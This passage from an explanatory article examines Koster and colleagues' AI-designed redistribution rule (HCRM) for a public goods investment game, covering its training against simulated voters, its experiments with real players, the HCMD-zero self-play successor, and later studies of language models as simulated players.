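The last column is the intercept, which measures the tendency to vote for HCRM when neither rule paid better. It was clearly positive against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. Some people voted for HCRM in those contests for reasons that the three factors don't capture and that did not influence the virtual players.

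### Predicted votes against real ones

The preprint lists HCRM's share of the vote among virtual players next to its share among people, so readers can check how well the simulation matched real votes. The comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule matters most, because HCRM was trained against that rule.

| Endowments | Predicted HCRM share | Real HCRM share | Real ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 51.3% | 43.5% | 372 |
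| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 51.0% | 51.8% | 332 |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 51.6% | 58.2% | 328 |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 51.5% | 51.1% | 364 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 51.9% | 64.5% | 372 |

The simulation predicted a narrow win in every condition. It was about right in two of them and missed by 7 to 13 points in the others, partly by chance. With 372 ballots, a vote share has a standard error of about 2.6 points if every ballot is independent, and about 5 points if the four members of a group always vote alike. The 7.8-point miss in the most unequal condition could be chance if groups vote alike, but the 12.6-point miss at equal endowments is hard to explain by chance under either assumption.

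The last row can be checked a second way. With equal endowments, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules produce identical payouts, so HCRM's contests against them are the same contest held twice with different people. The simulation predicted 52 per cent of the vote for HCRM both times. Real players gave it 64.5 per cent in one and 59.9 per cent in the other, which had only 132 ballots.

The simulation predicted the order of HCRM's vote shares against the three fairness rules better than their sizes. Averaged across the five conditions, it predicted that HCRM would win 63.7 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 54.5 per cent against the libertarian and 51.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian. The actual shares were in the same order, at 65.9, 60.9 and 53.8 per cent, and the simulation predicted the winner in 14 of the 15 pairings. The gap between prediction and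 result was widest against the libertarian rule, where the regression also shows the largest unexplained tendency to vote for HCRM.

For training, the ranking matters more than the margins, since the designer network needs only a signal of whether a change to its rule wins or loses votes. But the gains it was trained to find were only one or two points, while the simulation was off by six on average. The network could easily learn something that people wouldn't notice or wouldn't like, and only the contests with real players could show whether it had.

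### Players who climb towards their own earnings

If people simply learn to earn as much as they can, a designer does not need recordings of their play to simulate them. Koster and colleagues tested this idea by building a second population of simulated players without data on human contributions.

Each rational player has a number *g*, which the researchers call generosity, and contributes

*c*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / (1 + exp(−*g*ᵢ)).

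A generosity of 0 means giving half the endowment, 1 means giving 73 per cent and −1 means giving 27 per cent. The player draws its first *g* at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After each round it works out how its earnings would change if *g* were slightly higher and everybody else's contribution stayed the same, and it moves *g* in the direction that pays:

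new *g*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ + αᵢ × (slope of *y*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ with respect to *g*ᵢ).

Each player's learning rate α is also drawn at random, from a gamma distribution with an average of 3, so some players adapt faster than others. (The preprint's update formula omits α, although the text defines it as the rate at which contributions change.) The researchers also tried wider spreads for both random draws and kept the setting whose trained rules carried over best to players with other settings.

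For example, a player with 10 coins, a generosity of 0 and a learning rate of 1 starts by contributing 5 coins. Under equal sharing it loses 0.6 coins for each coin it contributes, so it cuts its contribution to 1.8 coins in the second round and 0.8 in the third. Under the libertarian rule it gains 0.6 coins for each coin it contributes, so its contribution rises from 5 to 8.2 to 9.2.

This player is rational only in a narrow sense. It knows the redistribution rule exactly, which no real participant did, but it ignores later rounds and how others might respond to its choice. It also searches only close to its current contribution, so it can miss the best one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule in (10, 4, 4, 4), the head player earns most by giving nothing if the tail players give everything. But if it starts above 8 coins, each additional coin it contributes returns slightly more than one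 coin, so it raises its contribution to 10.

Rational players vote by the same formula as virtual players. Koster and colleagues explain that they did this to avoid unduly disadvantaging rational players. The rational mechanism, RM, therefore learned from simulated votes based on a formula derived from human data. The experiment that compared RM with HCRM compared two models of how people contribute, rather than a method that uses human data with one that uses none. The rational players were also inconsistent, since they chose contributions to raise their earnings but voted on payouts alone.

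### Experiment 3: HCRM against the rational mechanism

In Experiment 3, each of 184 new groups played under both HCRM and RM, in balanced order. HCRM won 421 of the 736 votes, or 57.2 per cent (P < 0.001).

| Endowments | Votes for HCRM | HCRM share |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 82 of 148 | 55.4% |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 74 of 144 | 51.4% |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 96 of 144 | 66.7% |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 98 of 152 | 64.5% |
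| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 71 of 148 | 47.9% |

When endowments were unequal, RM paid mainly the tail players and gave the head player very little. Although this favoured three of the four voters in each group, head players soon stopped contributing, and groups earned less under RM than under HCRM (*t* = 7.96, P < 0.001).

With endowments of (10, 2, 2, 2), if the head player keeps everything and the tail players contribute their combined 6 coins, the fund is 9.6, and a rule that gives the head player nothing can pay each tail player 3.2. If the head player contributes all 10 coins too, the fund is 25.6, and the rule could return those 10 coins and still pay each tail player 5.2. The tail players can therefore receive more under a rule that keeps the head player contributing than under one that leads the head player to stop.

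RM's training should have exposed this problem, since rational players also stop contributing when it doesn't pay. It may not have done so because a rational player responds to the return on its next coin, regardless of whether contributing was worth it overall. A rule could therefore keep a rational head player giving by paying well for the last few coins and badly for all the others, whereas a person would notice the overall loss. The voting formula would also favour such a rule, because it gives so little weight to the head player's coins.

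Koster and colleagues conclude that human data "may be crucial" in designing mechanisms with AI, and the experiment gives this some support. Two designer networks differed only in the simulated players they trained with, and the rule from the network trained with imitations of people (HCRM) won more votes from real people than the other rule (RM). The advantage was uneven, though. HCRM won 53 more ballots than half the total, and 46 of those came from (10, 6, 6, 6) and (10, 8, 8, 8). In the two most unequal conditions, where RM's neglect of the head player might have lost it the most votes, HCRM took 156 of 292 ballots, a lead that chance could easily produce.

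At equal endowments, HCRM and RM were about equally popular (P = 0.617), and Koster and colleagues infer that rational models may describe people well when everyone starts from the same position. The votes are not enough to show this, because two quite different simulated populations can lead to rules that people like equally. Under equal sharing, a rational player with 10 coins almost stops contributing within a few rounds, while real players with equal endowments cut their contributions much more gradually.

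The experiment also tested only one kind of simulated player that wasn't based on human contributions. Economists have long had simple models of people who contribute if others do, or who care about fairness, and a designer network trained on those might have come closer to HCRM. It is still unclear whether HCRM's success needed a neural network trained on thousands of records, or only a player a little less selfish and short-sighted than the rational one. Later in 2022, Balaguer and colleagues aimed to avoid assumptions about behaviour altogether by letting their mechanism compete for votes against copies of itself and learn directly from participants' feedback. Several of the same researchers returned to the wider idea of learning economic policies from data in a perspective article, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025).

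### Better and worse imitations since 2022

Later work on public goods games supports the decision to learn from recorded play. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, researchers fitted a linear model to games under 320 conditions, then used it to predict how much groups would earn in 20 new games if players could punish each other. The model was given the settings of each new game and how groups had fared in it without punishment, and it accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in earnings. The average forecast of 53 academics accounted for 2 per cent, and that of 500 lay people for 5 per cent. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model, although with only 20 games to compare, the confidence interval for its lead over the academics just included zero. By this measure, a designer who relied on intuition to predict how people will react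 to a new rule would do badly, but even a model built on thousands of players left nearly half the variation unexplained.

Large language models are now the obvious candidates for simulated players, since they need no training on the game. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play public goods games that people had played in earlier studies. One of those studies gave players endowments of 20, 50 or 80 dollars, and the richest players contributed much less in these mixed groups than in groups with equal endowments. The simulated groups reproduced the direction of that effect, and of the effects of two other changes to the game, but often exaggerated the size. Such a simulation would be a poor guide for a designer network that depends on margins of one or two points.

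Simulated players can also match people's average contribution while behaving differently in other ways. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compares language models with people in a public goods game where players can join a group that allows rewards and punishments. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, against 18.3 for people. But people punished more often than they rewarded, with a ratio of punishments to rewards of 1.66, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88. Tests with simulated players like these might well give misleading results for a rule that penalises free riders.

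The test closest to the investment game is in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). Groups of four played ten rounds of equal sharing in which each coin returned 0.4 to its owner, as under the strict egalitarian rule. The players were freely downloadable language models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In the first round, eight of the eleven models with complete data contributed within ten percentage points of the human benchmark, which is half the endowment. By the tenth round people contribute only about 15 per cent, and no model came close to that. Seven models ended higher than they had begun, three did not change, and one declined. A designer who relied on such players would conclude that equal sharing works well and miss its main fault, the steady loss of contributions. Larger models may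 do better, but Bin Tareaf also tested a much older and simpler program that contributes when it sees others contribute, and its contributions fell from 48 per cent to 7 per cent, much as people's do.

Language models imitate people better when researchers give them information learned from real players. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, turned the records of 3,691 people into short profiles that score habits of play from 0 to 10, and had language models act out these profiles in 250 games with new people and new rules. Profiles with a single well-chosen habit brought the simulated results closer to the human ones than no profile or a general-purpose character description did. Longer profiles gave no clear further gain, and some habits made the predictions worse. Profiles from a different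 kind of game, such as bargaining, helped in some cases and hurt in others. A designer working on a problem other than sharing an investment would therefore probably have to start by recording people at that problem, as Koster and colleagues did with theirs.

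## Training the designer network to win votes

Koster and colleagues trained the designer network with virtual players that contributed and voted. They adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine how it divides the public fund, in 10,000 updates that each followed the same steps.

### One update

1. The program sets up 512 groups of four virtual players, in eight sets of 64. The head player always has 10 coins, and the tail players have 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10, depending on the set.
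2. Every group plays ten rounds under the network's current rule.
3. A second batch of 512 groups plays ten rounds under the liberal egalitarian rule.
4. The program pairs each game in the first batch with one in the second and adds up every player's relative payouts in both. The voting formula turns the difference into a probability that the player votes for the network's rule.
5. The program adds the four probabilities in each pair and averages the totals over the 512 pairs. The result, *J*, is the expected number of votes per group and lies between 0 and 4.
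6. The program works out the gradient, which is how much *J* would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that raises *J*.

Each update takes 1,024 games, so training took about 10 million games. For the last step the researchers used RMSProp, a standard method that makes smaller changes to weights whose gradients have recently been large.

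The experiments used only five of these eight endowment settings. Koster and colleagues included the other three in training because a wider range helped avoid overfitting, which here means learning a division that works only for the exact endowments in the training games. A single network serves all eight settings, and *J* is an average over them, so an update that wins votes in (10, 8, 8, 8) and loses slightly fewer in (10, 2, 2, 2) counts as an improvement.

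After the last update, the researchers froze the weights. The network did not go on learning while real people played under its rule.

### How the network divides the fund

In each round the network receives the endowment, contribution and relative contribution of each of the four players, 12 numbers in all. It processes them with two graph networks, one after the other. A graph network treats its inputs as points joined by links, and here each player is a point linked to every other player.

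In the first graph network, one layer combines the numbers of each pair of players into 32 new ones. For each player, a second layer adds up the results from that player's pairs and combines the total with the player's own three numbers. A third layer summarises the whole group in another 32 numbers. The second graph network repeats the first two steps on these results and produces a single score for each player. By the usual count, the two networks together have about 7,700 adjustable weights, not many more than a virtual player has.

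A function called softmax then turns the four scores, *s*₁ to *s*₄, into shares of the fund:

share of player *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃) + exp(*s*₄)).

Four equal scores give everyone a quarter. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the first player 47.5 per cent and the others 17.5 per cent each. If three players have equal scores and the fourth player's score is 4 lower, the fourth player gets 0.6 per cent. The shares always add up to 1 and are always positive, so the network can pay someone almost nothing, but it cannot take coins from anyone's private account.

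The liberal egalitarian rule fits this form. If each score were the logarithm of a player's relative contribution, the softmax would divide the fund in proportion to relative contributions. The network can therefore come close to copying this competing rule, which would win it about half the votes, and further training may then increase its share.

The network applies the same layers to every player and every pair and adds up the results, so how the players are numbered doesn't affect their payouts. Two players with the same endowment and the same contribution always receive the same payout. Koster and colleagues point out that this prevents a rule that never gives anything to player 2. The rule can still treat the head player differently, because endowments are among the inputs and only the head player has 10 coins in an unequal group.

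### What the lack of memory rules out

The network receives information only about the current round and retains nothing from earlier rounds. Koster and colleagues left out memory to keep the rule simple enough to describe and to stop the network from tracking what a particular player had done.

Such a rule cannot penalize or reward players for what they did in earlier rounds. Someone who gives nothing for eight rounds and everything in the ninth receives the same ninth-round payout as someone who gave everything throughout, if all the endowments and contributions in that round are the same. The human referees in Experiment 4 had no such restriction.

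The network's lack of memory also removes a way of winning votes at the last moment. The division in the tenth round can affect the votes but comes too late to affect contributions. A designer who knew the round number could therefore pay the head player well for nine rounds and then give nearly all of the last fund to the tail players. The network doesn't receive the round number, although Koster and colleagues note that it could infer something about it if contributions change in a regular way over a block.

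Training still takes later rounds into account because the virtual players have memory and *J* depends on all ten rounds. A division that discourages contributions therefore lowers *J*, even if it looks popular in the round where it happens.

### Two routes from a division to a vote

A single round can illustrate the two ways a change in the network's weights affects votes. In the earlier round with endowments (10, 4, 4, 4) and a fund of 27.2 coins, if the network moves 3 per cent of the fund from the head player to the tail players, the head player loses 0.82 coins, or 0.08 of their endowment. Each of the three tail players gains 0.27 coins, or 0.07 of theirs. If all four players were undecided, the voting formula would credit the network with about 0.04 extra votes.

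The second effect comes later, when the virtual head player sees the smaller payout and the probabilities of its next contributions change. If the player gave one coin less in a single later round, and the shares stayed as they were under the liberal egalitarian rule, everyone's payout would shrink and the network would lose about 0.13 votes, three times what it had gained. A training method that counted only the first effect would keep taking coins from the head player.

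The first effect is easy to calculate. Given the contributions, smooth formulas determine the shares, then the payouts, then the voting probabilities. The program can therefore use backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, to calculate how a small change in any weight affects the votes.

The second calculation can't pass directly through the contributions because virtual players draw them at random as whole numbers. A tiny change in a payout slightly shifts the probability that a player gives 5 coins, but each game produces only one draw, and the gradient can't be calculated directly through it. Koster and colleagues used the method from *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015), which shows how to calculate gradients when some steps are smooth and others are random draws.

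For the random steps, the method uses the logarithm of the probability of what happened. Suppose a player gives either everything or nothing, each with probability ½, and the rule wins 3 votes if the player gives and 2 if not. Raising the probability of giving by a small amount raises the expected votes by the same amount, so the true slope is 1. Only one outcome occurs in each game, so the program multiplies the votes by the slope of the logarithm of that outcome's probability, which is 2 when the player gives and −2 when the player doesn't. The resulting estimate is either 6 or −4, and the average of the two is the true slope of 1.

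Such estimates need many games to average out. Schulman and colleagues describe reducing this variation by first subtracting a constant from the votes, ideally their average. Here the average is 2.5, so the two estimates become 0.5 × 2 = 1 and −0.5 × −2 = 1, which are both correct. Koster and colleagues likewise subtracted the batch average from *J*. In a real batch, the estimates would still vary, but much less.

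### The training formula

The two calculations come together in one expression, which Koster and colleagues call the surrogate objective:

*S* = *J* + stop(*J*) × Σᵢ Σₜ log *p*(stop(*c*ᵢᵗ)),

where *c*ᵢᵗ is the contribution of player *i* in round *t*, *p* is the probability that the virtual player gave to that contribution, and the sums run over the four players and rounds 2 to 10. The word "stop" tells the program to use a number's value but to treat it as a constant when it calculates gradients. The value of *S* has no meaning of its own. Its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the expected votes.

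The first term, *J*, accounts for the direct effect of payouts on votes. The second accounts for their indirect effect through contributions. It multiplies each game's votes by the logarithms of the probabilities of that game's contributions, so if a game won more votes than average, the update shifts the network towards payouts that make those contributions more likely. The network influences contributions only through the payouts that the virtual players respond to.

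The sum leaves out round 1 because players choose their first contributions before they have received anything under the rule, so the network's weights cannot affect the probabilities of those contributions. The division of the fund in round 1 still counts through the first term and its effect on later contributions. With four players and nine remaining rounds, the second term has 36 parts per game.

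Unlike many reinforcement learning programs, the designer network always produces the same shares from the same 12 inputs, rather than trying out actions at random. All the randomness comes from the players, and training requires calculating how the probabilities of their choices change with payouts. This can be done for virtual players, but a real player's contribution doesn't reveal those probabilities, so this form of training could not run on games with real people.

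The training also requires virtual players that respond realistically to small changes in payout, which predicting contributions does not directly test. An imitation could predict the next contribution well and still misjudge how much the head player would hold back after a slightly smaller payout. The designer network would then follow an incorrect gradient. The variety of rules in the pilot records reduces this risk, since the payouts vary for reasons other than the players' own contributions.

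### Votes as the only goal

The training aims to raise the number of votes a rule wins, rather than its chance of winning a majority. Suppose one rule wins all four votes in 4 out of 10 groups and one vote in each of the other 6, while another wins three votes in 6 groups and none in the other 4. The first rule would score higher in training because it averages 2.2 votes and the second averages 1.8, even though the second wins a majority in more groups. This goal matches the experiments, where each extra vote for a rule raised the odds that the group would play its last rounds under it.

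*J* includes neither the group's earnings nor the Gini coefficient, so any effect the trained rule has on productivity or equality is a by-product of winning votes from these simulated voters. The size of the fund matters because a bigger fund allows bigger payouts, and equality matters only because the voting formula gives a coin more weight when it goes to a poorer player.

Under the formula, an extra 0.1 in relative payout raises the probability of a vote by about 3.5 percentage points if the player is undecided, but by less than 1 point if the player already has a 94 per cent chance of voting for the rule. The effect is similarly small for players who are almost sure to vote against it. The updates therefore favour players who are undecided or nearly so, which matters for anyone in a permanent minority.

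### A rival chosen by the researchers

*J* counts votes in contests with one opponent, the liberal egalitarian rule, which stayed the same through all 10,000 updates. This rule had won the simulated tournament. The preprint presents the choice of rivals as one way people keep control of the process.

The network trains better against a strong rival. If the rival were weak, many virtual players would be almost certain to vote for the network's rule early in training, and further improvements would barely change *J*. Votes were close enough against the liberal egalitarian rule that small changes affected *J*. They were still close at the end of training, when the network's rule won an average of 2.06 simulated votes per group, compared with the 2 that a perfect copy of the rival would have won. According to the preprint, simulations show that the liberal egalitarian rule is already optimal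 in the (10, 2, 2, 2) condition, in which case the network could not improve on it there.

But beating one strong rule doesn't make HCRM the most popular rule possible. Koster and colleagues found no voting cycles within their family of rules, but HCRM lies outside it. Another network trained to beat HCRM might succeed, and its rule might lose to the liberal egalitarian one, which would create a cycle. HCRM's wins over RM, the human referees and the other two fairness rules make it look robust, though none of those opponents was designed to exploit its weaknesses.

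The method also depends on having a good rival rule to train against. In the investment game, philosophers had supplied the candidate rules and economists had turned them into formulas. For a less familiar problem, a designer might have no strong rival.

### HCMD-zero: a network that competes with itself

Balaguer and colleagues designed HCMD-zero to work without such a rival and presented it in 2022 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The method also needs no hand-written voting formula, and it updates its model of the players as the rule changes. They took inspiration from programs that learned games such as Go by playing against themselves.

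Training begins with an untrained network that divides the fund arbitrarily, and then goes through three phases seven times:

- In the *acquire* phase, groups of four real people play two ten-round games and vote for the one they preferred. Both games use the same rule, the network's latest, but the players don't know this.
- In the *model* phase, the researchers train new virtual players on all the records so far. One network imitates contributions, as before. A separate, simpler model learns to predict votes from the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players in all ten rounds, 120 numbers in total.
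- In the *optimise* phase, the network competes for the votes of these virtual players against a copy of itself, for 2,000 updates (10,000 in the last round of training).

Identical copies of the network always tie on average when they compete, so their score can't measure progress. But the gradient still shows which small change to one copy would win votes from the other.

The two identical games in the first phase provide useful data because people play them differently. One game might go well because the head player happened to be generous, and the votes are then evidence of what people like about such a game. People always play the second game with more experience, so some of the difference may come from practice.

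The learned voting model tests an important assumption in the original study, that voters judge payouts relative to their endowments. The model is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't divide payouts by endowments. If it received payouts in coins, as the description suggests, it had no built-in bias towards poorer players.

To decide when to stop training, the researchers ran a simulated tournament among the networks from every stage. Each later version won more votes than the earlier ones, but the gains shrank, and the seventh brought no meaningful improvement.

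#### What HCMD-zero achieved

The seven stages used 414 groups, or 1,656 people. Balaguer and colleagues then tested the final rule on new players against the liberal egalitarian rule. It won 54.3 per cent of the votes, about the same share as HCRM had won against that rule, and at least half in every endowment condition. Contributions were similar under both rules. The p-value, corrected for the tendency of group members to vote alike, was just under 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the abstract, Balaguer and colleagues claim that participants consistently preferred the method's rules to "baseline alternatives", but this test included only one alternative and its result was borderline.

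The final rule resembled HCRM. Both return almost nothing to players who give little, and this tendency grew stronger during training in HCMD-zero. In (10, 8, 8, 8), if the head player gave nothing and the tail players gave 2 coins each, the head player's share of the fund was about 17 per cent after the fourth stage and 6.1 per cent after the seventh. HCMD-zero never trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, so the resemblance is good evidence that HCRM's shape doesn't depend on training against that rule. The shape may still depend on what the two projects share, including the game, the type of network and the absence of memory.

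Balaguer and colleagues also stress that they needed little data. They used 1,242 ten-round games, while the earlier study used 4,809. They acknowledge that players dropped out of some of the earlier games. Compared with the 2,491 complete ones, HCMD-zero used about half as much data, not a quarter. The claim to need no human knowledge is also too strong, because the researchers took the network's design from the earlier study and trained the network on the same five endowment conditions in which they later tested it.

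The HCMD-zero paper describes the earlier method as modelling players once and assuming that their behaviour doesn't change with the rule. This is somewhat unfair, since the earlier study also repeated its cycle and drew on games played under earlier versions of HCRM. HCMD-zero differs in making the repetition a fixed procedure with a test for when to stop.

Balaguer and colleagues offer some evidence that repetition matters. Models of players from early stages became progressively worse at predicting the behaviour of later groups. On data from the fourth stage, the second-stage model had a normalised error of 23.3 per cent and the third-stage model had 13.8 per cent. They conclude that people's behaviour changed as the rule did. That is plausible, but the third-stage model had also trained on 51 more groups than the second-stage model, so part of its lower error may come from having more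 data.

Because the network starts untrained, real people have to play under bad rules while it learns. In the first stage, 73 groups played for money under an untrained rule. This does little harm in a short online game, but Balaguer and colleagues say their method is viable only where it is safe to gather data under unfinished policies. For real-world problems, they suggest restricting the possible rules in advance, for example by starting from a network trained on simulated data.

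#### Later work by the same team

A companion paper, *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), deals with people's changing behaviour in another way. Its training method has an inner loop, in which simulated participants learn how best to respond to a fixed rule, and an outer loop, which improves the rule based on what they learned. The method therefore evaluates a rule by how participants behave throughout the time they are learning to respond to it. The researchers tested the resulting rules with artificial learners and people.

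Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, applied the approach to a game in which players receive resources from a common pool and decide how much to give back. They again trained networks to imitate people and then trained an allocation rule in the simulated economy. Their main result was that groups produced a larger surplus under this rule than under simpler ones. After examining how the network allocated resources, they wrote an explainable rule that performed about as well and that players preferred to the network's.

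## The rule the network learned

Nobody could learn how HCRM treats a player by reading its weights, but its decisions are easier to study. The network has no memory, so the same inputs produce the same shares in every round. Koster and colleagues could therefore try every combination of contributions and plot the resulting shares in a single picture for each endowment condition, which they call a beach plot.

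### How to read a beach plot

The horizontal axis shows the tail players' relative contribution, from nothing on the left to everything on the right. The vertical axis shows the head player's relative contribution, from nothing at the bottom to everything at the top. The colour at each point shows what fraction of the public fund goes to the head player, with warm colours meaning more for the head player and cool colours more for the tail players. In the top right corner, everyone contributes everything. In the bottom right corner, the head player keeps all 10 coins while the tail players contribute all of theirs.

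Koster and colleagues averaged the three tail players' contributions because, as they explain in the preprint, four contributions don't fit on two axes. A tail average of two thirds can mean that all three gave two thirds, or that two gave everything and one gave nothing. The plot also doesn't show how the rule splits the tail players' share among them.

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the plot is a single colour because the head player always gets a quarter of the fund. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, straight lines of equal colour fan out from the bottom left corner, because the head player's share depends only on the ratio between the two relative contributions. The lines also fan out under the libertarian rule, but the colours are warmer across the whole plot when the tail players are poorer, because the head player's coins then make up more of the fund. The table gives the head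 player's share at five points for endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4).

| Head gives | Tails give | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 25% | 45.5% | 25% |
| Half | Everything | 25% | 29.4% | 14.3% |
| Everything | Half | 25% | 62.5% | 40% |
| Half | Half | 25% | 45.5% | 25% |
| Nothing | Everything | 25% | 0% | 0% |

### What the surface shows

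Koster and colleagues describe HCRM as "broadly liberal egalitarian". It returns money to players mainly according to the fraction of their endowment that they contribute, which favours people who start with little. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a player who gives half of their endowment receives half as much as a player who gives everything, but HCRM returns almost nothing to players unless they give about half or more.

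The evidence for this threshold comes from games that people played. Koster and colleagues plotted average payout against average contribution, with one dot for each head player and one for the average of the tail players in each game. The threshold of "about half" is approximate because each dot averages ten rounds, so a head player who gave everything in five rounds and nothing in the other five appears in the same place as one who gave 5 coins every time.

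Balaguer and colleagues compare the shape of HCMD-zero's rule to a ReLU, a function that stays at zero up to a certain point and then rises in a straight line. They interpret that point as a threshold below which the rule treats any contribution as free riding.

The learned rules are stricter than the liberal egalitarian rule with players who contribute a little, but not with those who contribute nothing. The liberal egalitarian rule already pays them nothing, and HCRM may be slightly milder because its shares are always above zero. HCMD-zero's final rule, for example, paid 6.1 per cent of the fund to a head player who contributed nothing.

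HCRM counts contributions as fractions of endowments, as the liberal egalitarian rule does. Like both the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules, it makes a player's payout depend heavily on the player's own contribution. It shares little with the strict egalitarian rule apart from an equal split when everyone gives the same fraction, which the liberal egalitarian rule also produces. The threshold comes from none of the three rules and lies outside the family of rules that the researchers built from them. Koster and colleagues write that HCRM "creatively combines ideas from across the political spectrum", but it is closer to a liberal egalitarian rule with a penalty for contributing too small a fraction of one's endowment.

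### What a threshold does to incentives

A simplified rule can show why a threshold might help. It subtracts one half from each player's relative contribution, counts anything below zero as zero, and divides the fund in proportion to what remains. This rule takes the description of HCRM literally. The network's own surface is smoother, and its numbers will differ.

The next table compares what the head player earns in a round under this threshold rule and under the liberal egalitarian rule if all three tail players give everything. Earnings include the coins the head player keeps.

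| Head player gives | Liberal egalitarian, (10, 4, 4, 4) | Threshold rule, (10, 4, 4, 4) | Liberal egalitarian, equal endowments | Threshold rule, equal endowments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 coins | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 coins | 9.4 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 coins | 8.9 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 coins | 8.7 | 7.3 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| 10 coins | 8.8 | 8.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The second column shows the liberal egalitarian rule's weakness in unequal groups. The head player earns almost the same by contributing 10 coins as by contributing 5, which fits the flat contributions in Experiment 1. Under the threshold rule, the five extra coins raise the head player's earnings by 3.8, so a head player who already gives more than half will soon see that giving more pays. With equal endowments, the same increase raises a player's earnings by 11 coins under the threshold rule and 3 under the liberal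 egalitarian rule.

But even with the threshold, a head player in (10, 4, 4, 4) earns more by giving nothing (10 coins) than by giving everything (8.8 coins). To make full contribution worthwhile, a rule would have to pay the head player more than 28.4 per cent of the fund when everyone gives everything, or more than 39.1 per cent in (10, 2, 2, 2). A rule that rewards equal relative contributions equally pays 25 per cent. The threshold also creates a risk, because a head player who gives half earns the least and can do better by giving either more or less, so whether it helps depends on which way people move.

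The threshold also increases rivalry between players. Suppose all four players have 10 coins and give 7. Each receives 11.2 coins under either rule. If the other three then raise their contributions to 10, a player who stays at 7 still receives 11.2 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule but only 7.0 under the threshold rule, although the fund has grown by about a third. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues conclude from a second set of beach plots, which show each player's earnings in coins, that HCRM gives head and tail players a strong incentive to compete to contribute more. The libertarian rule creates no such competition.

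A threshold could also win votes without changing anyone's contributions. In the earlier worked round, where the head player gave 5 of 10 coins, the threshold rule would pay the head player nothing and each tail player 9.1 coins, compared with 3.9 and 7.8 under the liberal egalitarian rule, so three voters would gain and one would lose. The network's training took into account both this effect and the threshold's effect on later contributions.

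HCMD-zero's results favour the simpler explanation. Its rule had a similar threshold, but Balaguer and colleagues report that contributions under it only matched those under the liberal egalitarian rule. Contributions should have been higher if the threshold strongly encouraged head players to give more.

### Surplus and equality

Koster and colleagues judge the rules by two measures that played no part in training. The surplus is a group's total earnings divided by its total endowments. It is 1 if nobody contributes and 1.6 if everybody contributes everything. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in the four players' earnings at the end of a game. A good rule would bring groups close to a surplus of 1.6 and a Gini coefficient of 0.

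How close a rule gets depends on how people respond to it. The table gives both measures for five possible outcomes in (10, 4, 4, 4).

| Outcome | Surplus | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes, any rule | 1.00 | 0.205 |
| Strict egalitarian, only the tail players contribute, giving everything | 1.33 | 0.257 |
| Liberal egalitarian, only the tail players contribute, giving everything | 1.33 | 0.092 |
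| Libertarian, everyone gives everything | 1.60 | 0.205 |
| Strict or liberal egalitarian, everyone gives everything | 1.60 | 0 |

The libertarian rule encourages contributions but leaves the starting inequality unchanged. Equal sharing could produce the best outcome, but it can also make inequality worse than if nobody had contributed, because the richest player can keep every coin and still collect a quarter of the fund. The liberal egalitarian rule keeps inequality low even when the richest player contributes little, but it produces a smaller fund.

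Koster and colleagues conclude that HCRM achieved a "favourable trade-off" between surplus and equality compared with its rivals. They support this with a plot of each game's Gini coefficient against the logarithm of its surplus. The claim is plausible because HCRM resembles the liberal egalitarian rule, which limits inequality, and adds a penalty that should discourage people from holding back contributions. But they test only the comparison with RM. The reported t statistic of 7.96 implies an average gain in surplus of about 0.6 standard deviations of the difference between a group's two games, a clear advantage over a rule that had driven head players away.

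HCRM's advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule is less certain. The article gives no average surplus or Gini coefficient for either rule, and the plot combines games from endowment conditions with very different levels of starting inequality. Balaguer and colleagues made the same comparison for HCMD-zero, a similar successor to HCRM, and found that it matched the liberal egalitarian rule on both measures.

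What counts as "favourable" also depends on how much one values equality. Someone who cared only about total earnings might prefer the libertarian rule, which gives everyone a reason to contribute everything. The votes in the study don't settle how much equality is worth, because people voted on their own experience of two rules and never chose between a richer group and a more equal one.

### Sanctions

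Koster and colleagues interpret the threshold as showing that people in social dilemmas prefer rules that allow free riders to be punished. They cite *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, a 2006 paper in Science by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues. Participants in its experiment repeatedly chose between a group whose members could punish or reward each other and a group where they could not. Most started in the group without sanctions, but over time almost everyone moved to the other one, where contributions were high.

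Both studies found that a system with penalties can become popular once people have experienced it, but the penalties are quite different. In the 2006 experiment, players decided whom to punish and paid for it out of their own earnings, so punishment cost the group money. Under HCRM, the computer withholds part of a player's payout and gives it to the others, so the group loses nothing and nobody pays to punish. A player can lose at most their share of the fund, so one who contributes nothing still keeps the whole endowment.

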